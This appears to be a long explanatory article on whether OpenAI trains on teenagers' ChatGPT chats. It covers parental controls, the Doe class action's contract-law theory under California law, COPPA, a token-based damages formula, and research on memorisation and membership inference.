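To do this, the mother of the 15-year-old with the stomach aches would open "Parental controls" in her own ChatGPT settings and send an invitation to her daughter's phone number or email address. Nothing would change until the girl accepted. The girl could also send the invitation, which her mother would then have to accept. A parent can link to several teenagers, but a teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time, so only one of this girl's separated parents could control the setting.

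Once the girl has agreed to link their accounts, her mother can select her name and turn off "Improve the model for everyone". The girl, who controlled this setting before linking, can see the change but cannot reverse it while the link lasts. Apparently, she also cannot turn the setting off if her mother leaves it on. To keep her chats out of training, she would have to persuade her mother, unlink the accounts or use temporary chats.

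OpenAI also warns that some changes take time and that a setting may apply only to new conversations, so the girl may need to start a new chat after her mother turns training off.

Parental controls do not let the mother read her daughter's chats. This protects the girl's privacy, but it also means the mother decides whether OpenAI can train on the chats without knowing what her daughter has written.

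OpenAI does not describe any check that the adult is a parent. According to Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen*, the person sending the invitation selects "My child" or "My parent or guardian". A teenager could presumably invite a 19-year-old cousin as a parent or guardian.

Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does it, OpenAI notifies the parent, who can no longer manage the settings. OpenAI says that unlinking lifts a parent's block on the Health feature, but it does not say what happens to a training setting the parent had turned off. Even if the setting stays off, the teenager could then turn it back on.

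The link also ends when OpenAI identifies the account holder as 18 or older. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* promises both account holders about a week's notice. The new adult gets full control, and existing settings stay the same except for the teen protections. If training was on at 17, it should still be on at 18, and OpenAI doesn't mention asking the new adult to confirm that choice.

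OpenAI can also mistake a 16-year-old for an adult. The parent then loses control of the training setting, and only the teenager can correct the mistake, by verifying their age.

### When no parent is linked

Linking to a parent's account is optional, and a teenager who has not done so controls the training setting alone. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that users, including those the company has classified as under 18, can control the setting themselves. OpenAI states its general default for personal accounts without an exception for teenagers, so a 13-year-old starts with the same setting and the same default as an adult.

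To turn the setting off, a child has to know that it exists and understand roughly what it does. Only a minority of children in the Common Sense Media survey were sure that chatbots might learn from what people tell them.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) requires a parent's permission for every user under 18, but this permission is separate from account linking. A teenager may have a parent's spoken permission without a linked account, or may have neither. According to Bot Mutiny, the Doe complaint accuses OpenAI of having no contact with parents, let alone getting valid permission from them. The allegation fits unlinked accounts better than linked ones, where OpenAI is at least in contact with someone who claims to be a parent.

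### What ChatGPT for Teens changed

Both children in the Doe case started using ChatGPT after parental controls became available but before ChatGPT for Teens.

| Date | Event | Effect on the training setting |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | Linked parents can turn it off |
| January 2026 | The 16-year-old boy starts using ChatGPT | |
| 20 January 2026 | OpenAI announces the age prediction rollout | No change announced |
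| February 2026 | The 12-year-old girl starts using ChatGPT | |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | No change announced |
| 13 October 2026 | The mother files the Doe suit | |

Model training seems to have been on by default for linked teenagers from the start. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) told parents they could opt their teenager out of it, and its screenshot of a sample teenager's account shows the setting on. The mother in the Doe case could in principle have linked her account to her son's and turned training off on his first day. Press reports of the complaint don't say whether she did so, or when she learned that her children were using ChatGPT.

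OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) presents its age-prediction system as a way to give teenagers the right safeguards. The system estimates whether someone is under 18 from signals such as the general topics they discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. It can override an adult date of birth that a child gave at sign-up. If the system classifies an account as under 18, OpenAI adds content safeguards, limits some features and shows no ads. The document does not list a change to the training setting.

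ChatGPT for Teens brought a larger set of changes, which became available over several weeks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes study tools, homework reminders, break reminders, stricter rules on romantic language and new alerts to parents about eating disorders. It mentions data controls only in the caption to a picture of the parental controls, and it doesn't mention a different training default for teens. Neither does OpenAI's December 2026 help page, *ChatGPT for Teens*, which covers similar features, or its *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, which compares adult and teen accounts on matters such as ads, health records and safe search.

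Those omissions alone are weak evidence, since OpenAI might have changed the default without announcing it. But the October and November help pages both list the setting as on for linked teenagers, and Engadget reported the same default after the August launch. The launch therefore changed what ChatGPT shows teenagers and how it encourages them to use it, but not the training default. The evidence for unlinked teenagers is a little less direct because it comes from OpenAI's general rule for personal accounts.

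One of the new features could reduce how much sensitive material OpenAI receives. Before some image uploads, ChatGPT may remind a teenager to check for private information. A girl about to send a selfie showing her acne might reconsider, though she can still send it.

The absence of ads is more relevant to the default. OpenAI shows ads to adults on the Free and Go plans but currently not to teenagers on any plan, so it can already treat accounts differently by age category. It could presumably turn training off for the same accounts without any new age check. In September 2025, OpenAI promised to "take the safer route" and apply teen settings when it was unsure of someone's age. That promise doesn't affect training, because teenagers and adults have the same default.

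Health is also on by default for eligible teenagers in the United States. They must choose to connect their records, but once they do, OpenAI may train on conversations that use those records unless someone turns the training setting off. A parent who turns Health off deletes the connected data from it, but existing chats remain. The teenager can still ask general health questions, and the training setting also applies to those.

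### Children under 13

OpenAI requires users to be at least 13, or older where a country's law sets a higher age, and to give accurate information when they register. If someone breaks these terms, OpenAI reserves the right to suspend their access or delete the account, but does not commit to doing so in every case.

In its privacy policy of 10 September 2026, OpenAI says it does not knowingly collect personal data from children under 13 and asks anyone who believes it has done so to email it. It says it will then investigate and, "if appropriate", delete the data. It does not explain when deletion would be inappropriate, or whether it would also look for the child's chats in datasets it has already prepared for training.

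The policy also lets OpenAI keep chats it has already de-identified for training, and makes no exception for children under 13. Under that wording, OpenAI could delete the 12-year-old's account and still keep her question about a normal weight for her age, with her name removed.

This process also depends on someone sending the email. That person is most likely to be a parent, who has to know about the account first. OpenAI does not say whether a child's own statement in a chat, like the one the 12-year-old reportedly made, would also prompt an investigation.

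Age prediction might identify such a child as a minor, but OpenAI describes only two categories, under 18 and 18 or older. Under the August launch rules, OpenAI puts anyone it estimates to be under 18 into ChatGPT for Teens. A 12-year-old correctly identified as a minor would therefore get the teen version, with training on by default, and keep an account that the terms do not allow, unless OpenAI has a separate way to detect younger children. It may well have one, but it does not describe one in these documents.

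OpenAI offers parental controls for teenagers, so they were not an obvious option for the 12-year-old either. If her mother had discovered the account and followed OpenAI's instructions, she would have asked the company to investigate and delete the data.

### Does linking give families a real choice?

OpenAI describes parental controls as "optional and flexible so families can choose what works best for them". This is fair for families that use them, since a parent can turn training off and the teenager can't turn it back on without ending the link, which alerts the parent. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, quoted in OpenAI's 2025 announcement, called the controls "a good starting point", though his organisation has since become much more critical of ChatGPT.

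There is also a good reason not to make linking compulsory. A girl who wants to ask about violence at home may avoid a service that requires her father's approval. But this is only a reason to let teenagers use ChatGPT without a link, not a reason for OpenAI to train on those teenagers' chats by default.

The main objection is that parents can't make this choice if they don't know the account exists. The parent also needs a ChatGPT account, the teenager has to agree to link the two accounts, and the parent has to find the right switch. Engadget warns that people unfamiliar with ChatGPT may find the settings hard to find, and its writer advises parents to turn training off.

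The Pew survey gives a rough idea of how many parents stop at the first step because they don't believe their teenager uses chatbots. If 64% of teenagers used chatbots and exactly half of parents believed that theirs did, then at least 14 of every 64 teenage users, or about 22%, had a parent who did not believe it. The share could be higher, because some of the parents who believed it may have had teenagers who did not use chatbots. The survey covered all chatbots, so the share for ChatGPT may differ.

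Press coverage of OpenAI's first report on teenage use, from October 2026, does not give the number of teenagers' accounts linked to a parent's, which would be useful to know here. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) gives the average in its headline and adds that fewer than 2% of teenagers used it for more than three hours without stopping. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), relaying Reuters, adds that almost half of those who saw a break reminder paused or ended the chat within five minutes. These figures are about how long teenagers spend on ChatGPT and do not show who controls their data.

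Parents can turn training off only for linked accounts, so the number of linked accounts limits how many they can keep out of training. As an invented example, if one teenager in ten had a linked account and half of those parents turned training off, parents would keep 5% of teenagers' accounts out of training. If all of those parents turned it off, the figure would be 10%, and the other 90% would depend on the teenagers themselves.

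Tests of parental controls have also found problems, though mostly with alerts and content. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* cites a November 2025 evaluation by the Family Online Safety Institute that found delays in enforcement, among other weaknesses. In October, Common Sense Media reported missing alerts from more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts, according to Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. OpenAI replied that a new link can take hours to become fully active, so most of the tests may have ended too early, 凤凰网 reported. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough.

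It is unclear whether the training setting has similar delays. Testers can see that an alert has not arrived, but they cannot tell from the settings page whether OpenAI left a chat out of training.

The simplest answer to the objection would be to turn training off for every account that OpenAI treats as under 18 and let families opt in. This would protect teenagers with unlinked accounts, even if their parents didn't know the accounts existed. OpenAI could argue that it would lose realistic examples of how teenagers ask for help, and that its models might serve them worse as a result. That loss would matter, but the company could try to recruit teenagers whose parents have agreed. An opt-in rule, like Microsoft's exclusion of teenagers, would still miss any child the company mistakes for an adult.

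## Does a child's click count as consent? The legal argument and its obstacles

The Doe plaintiffs argue that if a child's click on "Continue" when opening an account did not create a valid contract, OpenAI's terms never gave the company permission to use the child's data, whether the training setting was on or off.

### The argument in five steps

As Bot Mutiny and Blanco report it, the argument goes roughly like this:

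1. OpenAI requires a parent's permission for every user under 18.
2. Only the child clicks. OpenAI doesn't contact the parent at sign-up.
3. Under section 1568.5 of California's Civil Code, a child's statement that a parent agrees does not count as consent.
4. Section 6701 of California's Family Code makes some kinds of contract by minors void, and OpenAI's terms are of that kind.
5. The terms therefore never had legal effect. OpenAI cannot rely on the licence to train on the child's data, or on the clause that sends disputes to private arbitration.

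The complaint says it is the first to ask California courts to apply these laws to an AI company, but calls the application "straightforward". At most, the first two steps are straightforward, and OpenAI's own terms and help pages largely support them. Some parents did agree, and a few probably set up the account themselves. OpenAI could point to those families to argue that the members of the proposed class are too different for one trial.

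### What section 1568.5 covers

The third step relies on one sentence in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 891* (2021), which provides that "a representation by a minor" that a parent or guardian has agreed "shall not be considered to be consent for purposes of this chapter". It took effect on 1 January 2022, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, so it was in force for the whole period the proposed class covers.

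The scope of California Civil Code *§ 1568.5* (2021) is a bigger problem for the plaintiffs than its date. The section's phrase "this chapter" refers to the part of the code on consent to contracts, as the table of contents above the section shows. The section neither prohibits collecting a child's data nor lists when a parent must agree.

In early coverage of AB 891, Russell's *Social media platforms must get direct parental consent for minors* (2021) reported that companies would need a parent's direct consent before a minor could open an account. *AB 891 Clarifies That a Representation by a Minor* (2021), from the law firm LCW, describes a narrower bill for situations where a company already needs parental consent and gets it by asking the child. LCW's reading fits the enacted words better.

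So the plaintiffs still need a rule that requires the parent's consent, and ordinary contract law does not supply one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 891 (Cunningham)* (2021) lists four essentials of a contract: parties capable of contracting, their consent, a lawful object, and consideration (something of value given in exchange). Because the child is the party here, the required consent is the child's. Under section 6700 of the Family Code, a minor may generally contract "in the same manner as an adult".

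The requirement in this case comes from OpenAI's terms. OpenAI could say it is free to waive a condition it wrote itself. The plaintiffs could answer that the condition exists to protect children, so OpenAI has no right to waive it.

Section 1568.5 would badly weaken the possible defence that parents consented because their children said they did, but it probably can't make the terms void on its own. Most of the argument depends on section 6701. If that section applies, even a parent's real permission might not make valid a contract that the child had no power to make. If it doesn't apply, the child could make the contract without a parent.

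### Void and voidable contracts

A minor's contract in California is normally voidable, meaning it binds both sides until the minor cancels, or "disaffirms", it. Section 6710 allows the minor to do this "before majority or within a reasonable time afterwards". If a 16-year-old agrees to buy an amplifier in instalments, the shop has to honour the deal, but he can back out.

Section 6701 of the California Family Code lists the exceptions. A minor cannot "give a delegation of power", make a contract about land or buildings, or make one "relating to any personal property" that is "not in the immediate possession or control of the minor". The text current to January 2025 matches the 2010 edition. Contracts on this list are void, as a federal court noted in *K.D. v. Facebook*, an earlier ruling on minors and Facebook's terms.

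The Doe plaintiffs rely on the first and third exceptions. They have good reason to argue that the terms are void rather than voidable, because one ruling could then cover millions of people. Voidable terms stand until each child cancels them, and someone who was 17 in November 2022 may have waited too long. According to Bot Mutiny, the plaintiffs also call section 6701 a strict liability rule, meaning that it applies regardless of fault. On that view, it wouldn't matter that a child typed a false age or that OpenAI believed it.

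### Why this argument failed against Facebook

Another group of minors has already invoked section 6701 against Facebook, and lost twice. Their case concerned Sponsored Stories, a programme that, according to the law firm ZwillGen, put a user's name and profile picture beside an advertiser's logo and stated that the user had "liked" the company. The minors had stayed out of a $20 million settlement over the programme. They sued under an Illinois law on the commercial use of a person's identity, and argued that their consent to Facebook's terms was void.

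Judge Richard Seeborg of the Northern District of California, where the Doe case is now pending, dismissed the minors' claims against Facebook in March 2014. He treated Facebook's terms as an ordinary voidable contract. A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal in *C.M.D. v. Facebook, Inc.* (2015).

The judges rejected both of the exceptions that the Doe plaintiffs now cite. They held that a minor delegates power by appointing an agent to act on the minor's behalf and for the minor's benefit. Facebook used the names and pictures for its own purposes, so it was not the children's agent. The exception for personal property exists to stop minors from "contracting away future rights", and the judges held that permission to use a name and a face in advertisements did not involve such rights. They gave that second point only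 one sentence.

The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind the judge in the Doe case. It is still a problem for the plaintiffs, because it comes from the court that would hear their appeal and deals with the same statute and a similar contract. The minors in that case also lost at the earliest stage, before they could demand any documents from Facebook.

### Is training different from advertising?

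The delegation argument looks weak for training as well. When OpenAI trains a model on a girl's chat about acne, it is acting on its own behalf, much as Facebook was.

The property argument is more promising. A 13-year-old who clicks "Continue" gives OpenAI a licence to years of conversations she has not yet written, which sounds like signing away future rights. Once she sends a message, OpenAI has a copy on its servers and may keep a de-identified version after she deletes the original. Facebook could stop showing an advertisement, but OpenAI cannot easily remove one conversation's influence from a finished model.

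But Facebook's terms also covered things that its young users had yet to post. And permanence makes the possible harm worse but does not establish either of the statute's two requirements, that a chat is "personal property" and that it was outside the child's possession or control. Arguing that the words belonged to the girl makes it harder for the plaintiffs to say that she did not control them as she typed. They could reply that the licence concerns the copy on OpenAI's servers, which she does not control.

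A judge may well hesitate to accept that reply, because the consequences would go far beyond AI. A teenager's email, holiday photos and saved games are also stored on somebody else's servers, so the terms of almost every online service might be void for minors. Section 6701 would then override much of the general rule that minors can make contracts.

The plaintiffs' most useful precedent is probably *I.B. v. Facebook*, in which children had bought virtual currency with their parents' bank cards. Lexplug's *I.B. v. Facebook, Inc*, a summary for law students, reports that Judge Claudia Wilken read sections 6701(c) and 6710 as broadly protecting minors from their own lack of judgment. But those children spent money that plainly was not theirs, whereas the girl in the Doe case wrote about herself.

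Another obstacle is that the two children live in Hawaii, so they have to show that California law applies to them. ChatGPT's terms specify California law, but the plaintiffs say those terms are void. The court in *I.B.* faced a similar question about children outside California. It considered both Facebook's choice of California law and the protective purpose of the Family Code, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The Doe plaintiffs might have to rely more on that purpose and on OpenAI's headquarters being in California.

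Under the existing rulings, OpenAI has the stronger position on section 6701. The plaintiffs would need a judge to find that the *C.M.D.* panel's single sentence about property does not apply to a licence to train on private conversations. That is possible, but they can't count on it.

### If the terms are only voidable

The children could still try to cancel the terms under section 6710. The Facebook minors tried this too, by filing their lawsuit, but went on using the site. The Ninth Circuit held that they could not keep the benefits of the contract and reject the part they disliked. It therefore matters whether the two children in the Doe case have stopped using ChatGPT. Continued use could also defeat this argument for the proposed class, since a great many of its members presumably still use ChatGPT.

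Cancelling might not work retroactively either. In a 2014 blog post, *Court Rules That Kids Can Be Bound By Facebook's Member Agreement*, law professor Eric Goldman took the district court's ruling to mean that a minor can cancel only by closing the account, and that cancelling affects only what happens afterwards. He also pointed to *A.V. v. iParadigms*, in which students could not withdraw the licence for essays they had already submitted to the plagiarism checker Turnitin. The case is a close comparison because Turnitin also stored young people's writing and used it to serve other customers.

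Judge Wilken, by contrast, held that a minor can cancel a purchase of virtual currency after spending it and get the money back. If her approach carried over to data, the children could cancel the licence even for chats that OpenAI had already used, though returning a training example is much harder than refunding money. Under Goldman's reading, OpenAI could keep using anything it took before they cancelled.

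### The arbitration clause

ChatGPT's terms require most disputes with American users to go to a private arbitrator instead of a judge, and they bar class actions. If OpenAI can enforce those terms, the case as filed would effectively end. Each family would have to bring its own claim, and few would do so for a small sum.

The judge may first have to decide whether a judge or an arbitrator rules on the validity of the terms. In *Buckeye Check Cashing v. Cardegna* (2006), the US Supreme Court held that an arbitrator normally decides whether a contract as a whole is invalid, even if one side calls it void. The Court did not decide who rules on whether the parties ever made a contract at all, a question judges usually decide. This may be why the plaintiffs argue, as Blanco reports, that a contract forbidden by section 6701 was never formed. If the judge agrees, there is no arbitration agreement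 to enforce.

In *K.F.C. v. Snap* (2022), a girl in Illinois argued that she was too young to be bound by Snapchat's arbitration clause. The federal appeals court in Chicago sent her to arbitration because Illinois treats minors' contracts as voidable, meaning that a contract exists until the minor cancels it. If the Doe judge followed that reasoning and found OpenAI's terms voidable, an arbitrator, rather than the judge, could decide whether the children had validly cancelled them.

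California's state courts have been more favorable to minors. In *Berg v. Traylor* (2007), an appeals court let a child actor cancel his contract with a manager, including its arbitration clause, even though his mother had signed the contract and an arbitrator had already ruled against him. But the judge in *K.D. v. Facebook* held minors who had kept using the site to a clause limiting where users could sue. So the two Doe children would have a better chance of avoiding arbitration if they have stopped using ChatGPT.

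### Would void terms make the training unlawful?

If the terms are void, OpenAI loses the licence they contain, but that does not make training on the children's chats illegal. People often use information without a contract. A teacher who hears a pupil describe a panic attack, for example, needs no licence to think differently about anxious pupils afterwards. To win money, the plaintiffs have to show that some other rule forbids the use or requires OpenAI to pay for it.

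Copyright might protect a long, original message, but it is unlikely to protect a question about dinner. A privacy claim would depend on what the child expected and how OpenAI handled the data. The plaintiffs reportedly chose unjust enrichment instead, a claim that the defendant received a benefit at someone else's expense and that keeping it would be unfair. Such a claim usually fails if a valid contract covers the same subject, which explains why the plaintiffs attack the terms first.

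A 2020 Ninth Circuit decision on Facebook's tracking of people who had logged out gives the plaintiffs some help. The court said that California law can make a company give up profits it earned unjustly from personal data, even if the users lost no money. Without that principle, a child who cannot show a financial loss would struggle to keep the case in federal court.

OpenAI can still dispute that its gain was unjust. The children got homework help and advice in return, often for free. If a child gave a false age to sign up, OpenAI could add that it would be unfair to reward the lie. That argument is weaker for a 12-year-old's later chats than for her first sign-up, since she reportedly told ChatGPT her real age twice.

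### Why the case does not rest on COPPA

Blanco, relaying Open Class Actions, reports that the suit relies on the rules for minors' contracts rather than a privacy or consumer statute. He calls this an unusual legal bet. The obvious alternative, COPPA, has a consent rule much closer to what the plaintiffs want. A covered company must get verifiable parental consent before it collects, uses or discloses a child's personal information, so the child's click is not enough.

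But families cannot sue under COPPA. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and certain other public authorities, including state attorneys general, can enforce it. The law also covers only children under 13, so it would leave out the 16-year-old boy and probably most of the proposed class.

Even for his sister, the law applies only if OpenAI directs ChatGPT at children under 13 or actually knows that a particular user is that young. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13. The girl's case would be a good test of whether a company "knows" something because a child typed it to its chatbot.

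In its commentary on the 2025 revision of the COPPA rule, the FTC wrote that disclosing a child's information to third parties to train or develop AI is not "integral" to an online service. A company that wants to do this therefore needs a parent's consent to the disclosure, separate from consent to the service itself. The revised rule also forbids companies to keep children's information indefinitely. The deadline for complying with most of the revised rule was 22 April 2026, about two months after the girl began using ChatGPT.

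The statement about AI covers passing data to others, so the extra consent requirement would not automatically apply to OpenAI, which trains its own models. But training is still a use of the information, so the basic rule would apply. If COPPA covers the girl's account, OpenAI needed her parent's verifiable consent before training on her chats.

COPPA can also lead to a remedy missing from the reported demands in Doe. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Data Scraping Allegations Raised in Recent OpenAI Privacy Class Action Lawsuit* describes the FTC's case against Edmodo, an education technology company. The FTC required Edmodo to delete models and algorithms it had developed with personal information unlawfully collected from children. An order like that would protect a child's privacy more than money would, but a family can't ask for it under COPPA.

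State privacy statutes are another possible route, mainly for public authorities. For private plaintiffs, the contract theory has the advantage of applying one rule to everyone under 18, but it makes the case depend heavily on a Family Code section that was not written with data in mind.

### A share of OpenAI for every token

In the complaint, the plaintiffs argue that the children should get part of OpenAI. They compare the company to a thief who turns stolen grapes into wine, and argue that the victim should get the value of the wine. Bot Mutiny reports that the plaintiffs value OpenAI at more than $1 trillion.

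The comparison works in one respect, since courts sometimes make a deliberate wrongdoer hand over its profit when that is larger than the victim's loss. But wine is made almost entirely from grapes, while OpenAI's models also depend on other people's text, expensive chips and the work of its staff. A closer comparison would be a winemaker who used a few stolen grapes in a very large vat. The plaintiffs seem to accept part of this, since they ask only for the equity "attributable to" the data OpenAI allegedly took.

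The idea of paying users out of OpenAI's gains dates back to at least 2023. In June of that year, 16 people filed a class action against the company over personal data. IPWatchdog's *Class Action Suit Against OpenAI Underscores Valuable Property Right* (2023) suggested that the court could order a "data dividend" for consumers, covering the period of the misuse. A share in the company would go further, because its value could keep growing after the misuse had stopped.

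Dividing an award by tokens, as the plaintiffs ask, takes only simple arithmetic:

child's payment = value attributed to the class's data × (child's tokens ÷ all class tokens)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a court attributes $10 billion of OpenAI's value to the class's data, that the class supplied 5 trillion tokens, and that one child supplied 500,000. Each token is worth $10 billion ÷ 5 trillion, or $0.002, so that child would get $1,000. A child who typed only "hi", which is probably one token, would get $0.002.

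Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change to the example | Child's payment |
|---|---|
| None | $1,000 |
| The child supplied 1 million tokens | $2,000 |
| The class supplied 10 trillion tokens | $500 |
| The data accounts for $100 million of OpenAI's value | $10 |
| The data accounts for $100 billion of OpenAI's value | $10,000 |

The number of tokens in the child's own messages is the easiest input to establish. If the chat history still exists, a program can count them in seconds, though the parties would have to agree on how to count photos and voice recordings.

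The class total is harder to estimate. OpenAI can count the tokens in the accounts it still holds, but it doesn't know for certain which accounts belonged to minors. Its age prediction system could help, but would miss some children and include some adults. An expert could probably still give a defensible range.

The value attributed to the data is by far the hardest input to estimate, because no one can observe what OpenAI would be worth if it had never received a message from anyone under 18. An expert could try to estimate how much worse its models would be without those messages, and then how many customers it would have lost as a result. Both estimates would be uncertain, and they assume that the messages were used in training. The messages' share of all training tokens wouldn't determine their value either, because a carefully chosen example in post-training can affect a model more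 than thousands of pages of web text.

OpenAI would probably propose measuring the data's value by the price of buying similar data instead. If such conversations sold for $1 per million tokens (another invented figure), the whole class's data would be worth $5 million, and the child with 500,000 tokens would get 50 cents. The choice of measure therefore changes the award by a factor of 2,000 in this example.

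Token count is also a poor measure of the harm the suit describes. A girl's question about why everything makes her angry takes perhaps 20 tokens but reveals more about her than pasting in a history chapter of several thousand would. Teenagers who had switched training off would still be paid under the formula.

A judge could agree with the plaintiffs about the terms and still refuse to divide the money this way for the whole class. Something similar happened in *I.B. v. Facebook*, where the judge let the children proceed as a class on whether their purchases were void but turned down their claims for restitution, according to Courthouse News' *Child Class Certified Against Facebook*.

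## Can anyone show that a particular conversation trained a model?

The plaintiffs' demand for a stake in OpenAI assumes that the company trained its models on children's chats. An outsider is very unlikely to be able to prove, by testing ChatGPT, that any single chat was used in training. OpenAI could probably determine this from its own records, if it has kept them.

### Four claims that need different evidence

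When a parent says that OpenAI trained on her daughter's chat, she could mean any of four things.

| Claim | What would show it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The chat was eligible for training | The account's settings at the time and the type of chat | OpenAI, and partly the family |
| OpenAI selected the chat | A copy of it in a training dataset | OpenAI |
| The chat influenced the model | Records of the training run, or a statistical test of the model | Mostly OpenAI |
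| Someone can recover the chat from the model | Output that reproduces its text | In principle, anyone who can use the model |

Each claim usually depends on the ones above it, though a software bug could put an ineligible chat into a dataset. OpenAI could also select a chat and then drop it before training.

A chat can influence a model even when no one can recover the chat from it. If OpenAI trains on the 15-year-old's message about her stomach aches, the message influences the model, even if the change to the weights is too small for any test to detect.

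### Records that only OpenAI holds

The family in the Doe case can open each account and see whether the training setting is on now. Unless someone took a screenshot, they may have no way to tell whether it was on in February. OpenAI's logs may record that, as well as whether a child rated a reply. Rating a reply can make a chat eligible for training even after an opt-out.

If the case survives OpenAI's first objections, the plaintiffs could use discovery, the formal exchange of evidence, to ask for the setting histories of both accounts, the lists of chats OpenAI selected and a description of its filters. They could also question an engineer under oath. OpenAI could object that a request is out of proportion to the case or would expose trade secrets. Judges often then narrow the request or let only lawyers and outside experts see the material. In arbitration, the plaintiffs could probably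 demand much less evidence.

Even with access to the datasets, an expert might struggle to find one chat. OpenAI may have separated a de-identified copy from the child's account, so the expert would have to search for the child's own words. That works only if the family still has a record of them, which is a good reason not to delete the account. The search could also miss a chat that was used, because a filter or an annotator may have changed the wording or OpenAI may no longer have the dataset.

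The training claim that Law360 reported concerns millions of young users, and a random sample would be enough to test a claim about a group that large. An expert could pick 3,000 eligible chats by minors at random and search complete datasets for them. If 30 turn up, OpenAI selected roughly 1% of such chats. If none turns up, the share is probably below one in 1,000, because at that rate the chance of finding nothing is only 5% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The mother could not learn from either result whether OpenAI used her daughter's question about acne.

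### How much a model memorises

Without OpenAI's records, the remaining evidence is the model itself. A model memorises a text when it stores information about that particular text, beyond the general patterns it has learned. Memorisation is easy to confuse with learning general patterns. A model that correctly gives 2 to the power of 100 may have memorised the answer or learned to multiply.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorization alone by training small models on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn. The models stored up to about 3.6 bits per parameter, and adding more data did not raise that limit.

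As a rough illustration, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits at that rate. If its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, that is about 0.002 bits per token, or 0.2 bits for a 100-token message, while the answer to a single yes-or-no question can take a whole bit. But the per-token figure is an average, and models store far more about some texts than others.

For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted texts in the pre-training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, some once and others up to 256 times. The models memorised far more of the texts that were repeated often, and less when the rest of the training data was larger. The finished models had forgotten texts planted only in the first quarter of training, whereas texts from the last quarter left stronger traces. Post-training comes last, which is another reason why chats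 used there may leave more of a trace than chats used in pre-training.

Some of the planted texts were dialogues between people with random usernames. When the researchers gave the models a username and ten descriptions of people, the models picked the right description little more often than chance. When the models had to match a description to one of ten usernames, the best result was 34%, on dialogues the model had been trained on 64 times. Guessing would score 10%. The models could also recall personal facts from reworded biographies. A girl who mentions her bowel operation in 40 chats is therefore probably more exposed than one who mentions it once, even if she words it differently each time.

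Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) ran the closest recent experiment to post-training on private data, in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned four small models on data containing 800 email addresses and phone numbers, and varied how often each one appeared. They then gave the models the text that came before each detail and counted how often the models correctly produced the detail.

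| Times the detail appeared | Share of details recovered, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% to 0.8% |
| 5 | 0% to 47% |
| 10 | 0% to 88% |
| 50 | 46% to 100% |

In a second set of runs, with training settings chosen separately for each model, one model revealed about 30% of the details that appeared once in its training data, though the result varied a lot between runs. A single mention is therefore usually hard to recover, but that depends on how the developer trains the model. These models had at most about 2 billion parameters and were trained to identify personal details, which may have made them more likely to repeat those details. The experiment didn't cover stories about health or feelings.

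Larger models may leak more. In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) found that leakage of identifiers from ordinary prose rose from 4.0% to 12.1% as models grew from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Noor and colleagues also tested a form of differential privacy, which limits how much each example can change the model and adds random noise during training. With this method, they recovered none of the details, even those that appeared 50 times. But the models became worse at ordinary tasks. On one language test, a model's accuracy fell from 79% to 47%.

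### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the text, since models tend to do a little better on their training text. But any model will easily predict a common phrase like "thank you for your help", so a good test has to estimate how well the model would have predicted the text without training on it.

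In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models, with up to 1 billion parameters each, to test whether a given text had been used to train a model. They trained each comparison model on a random half of a collection of web texts, so about half the models had seen any given text. They could then check whether the model under test behaved more like those that had seen the text or those that hadn't.

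They scored the test by how often it ranked a random training text above a random unseen one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect test would score 1. When they trained models on each text once, as is typical, the scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.70, depending on the model. When they trained one model on the same texts ten times, the score rose to 0.80.

Wei and colleagues tried four simpler tests on their 8-billion-parameter model. The tests scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on biographies that appeared once in its training data, almost 0.9 on those that appeared 16 times, and close to 1 at 64 times. Morris and colleagues used a formula to predict that a simple test will do no better than chance on an average text in most modern models, because developers train them on so much data. They checked the formula only on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. A stronger test might also do somewhat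 better.

Fine-tuned models are easier to test. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes a test that detected 14.0% of training texts while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of other texts. An earlier method detected 1.8% at the same false alarm rate. The test compares the probabilities that the fine-tuned model and a pre-trained model give to each token. The family would probably need OpenAI's cooperation or a court order to get those probabilities for ChatGPT.

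### Why a rare false alarm can still mislead

The chance that a flagged chat was in the training data depends on how many of the tested chats OpenAI used, as well as on the test's false alarm rate. A false alarm rate of 0.1% therefore doesn't mean it is 99.9% certain that a flagged chat was used.

Suppose families submit 100,000 chats to a test with the detection and false alarm rates that Ilić and colleagues report. If OpenAI trained on 100 of the chats, the test would flag about 14 of those and about 100 of the other 99,900. The chance that OpenAI trained on any given flagged chat would then be only about 12%.

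| Share of chats OpenAI used | Correct flags | False flags | Chance that a flag is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,400 | 90 | 94% |
| 1 in 100 | 140 | 99 | 59% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14 | 100 | 12% |

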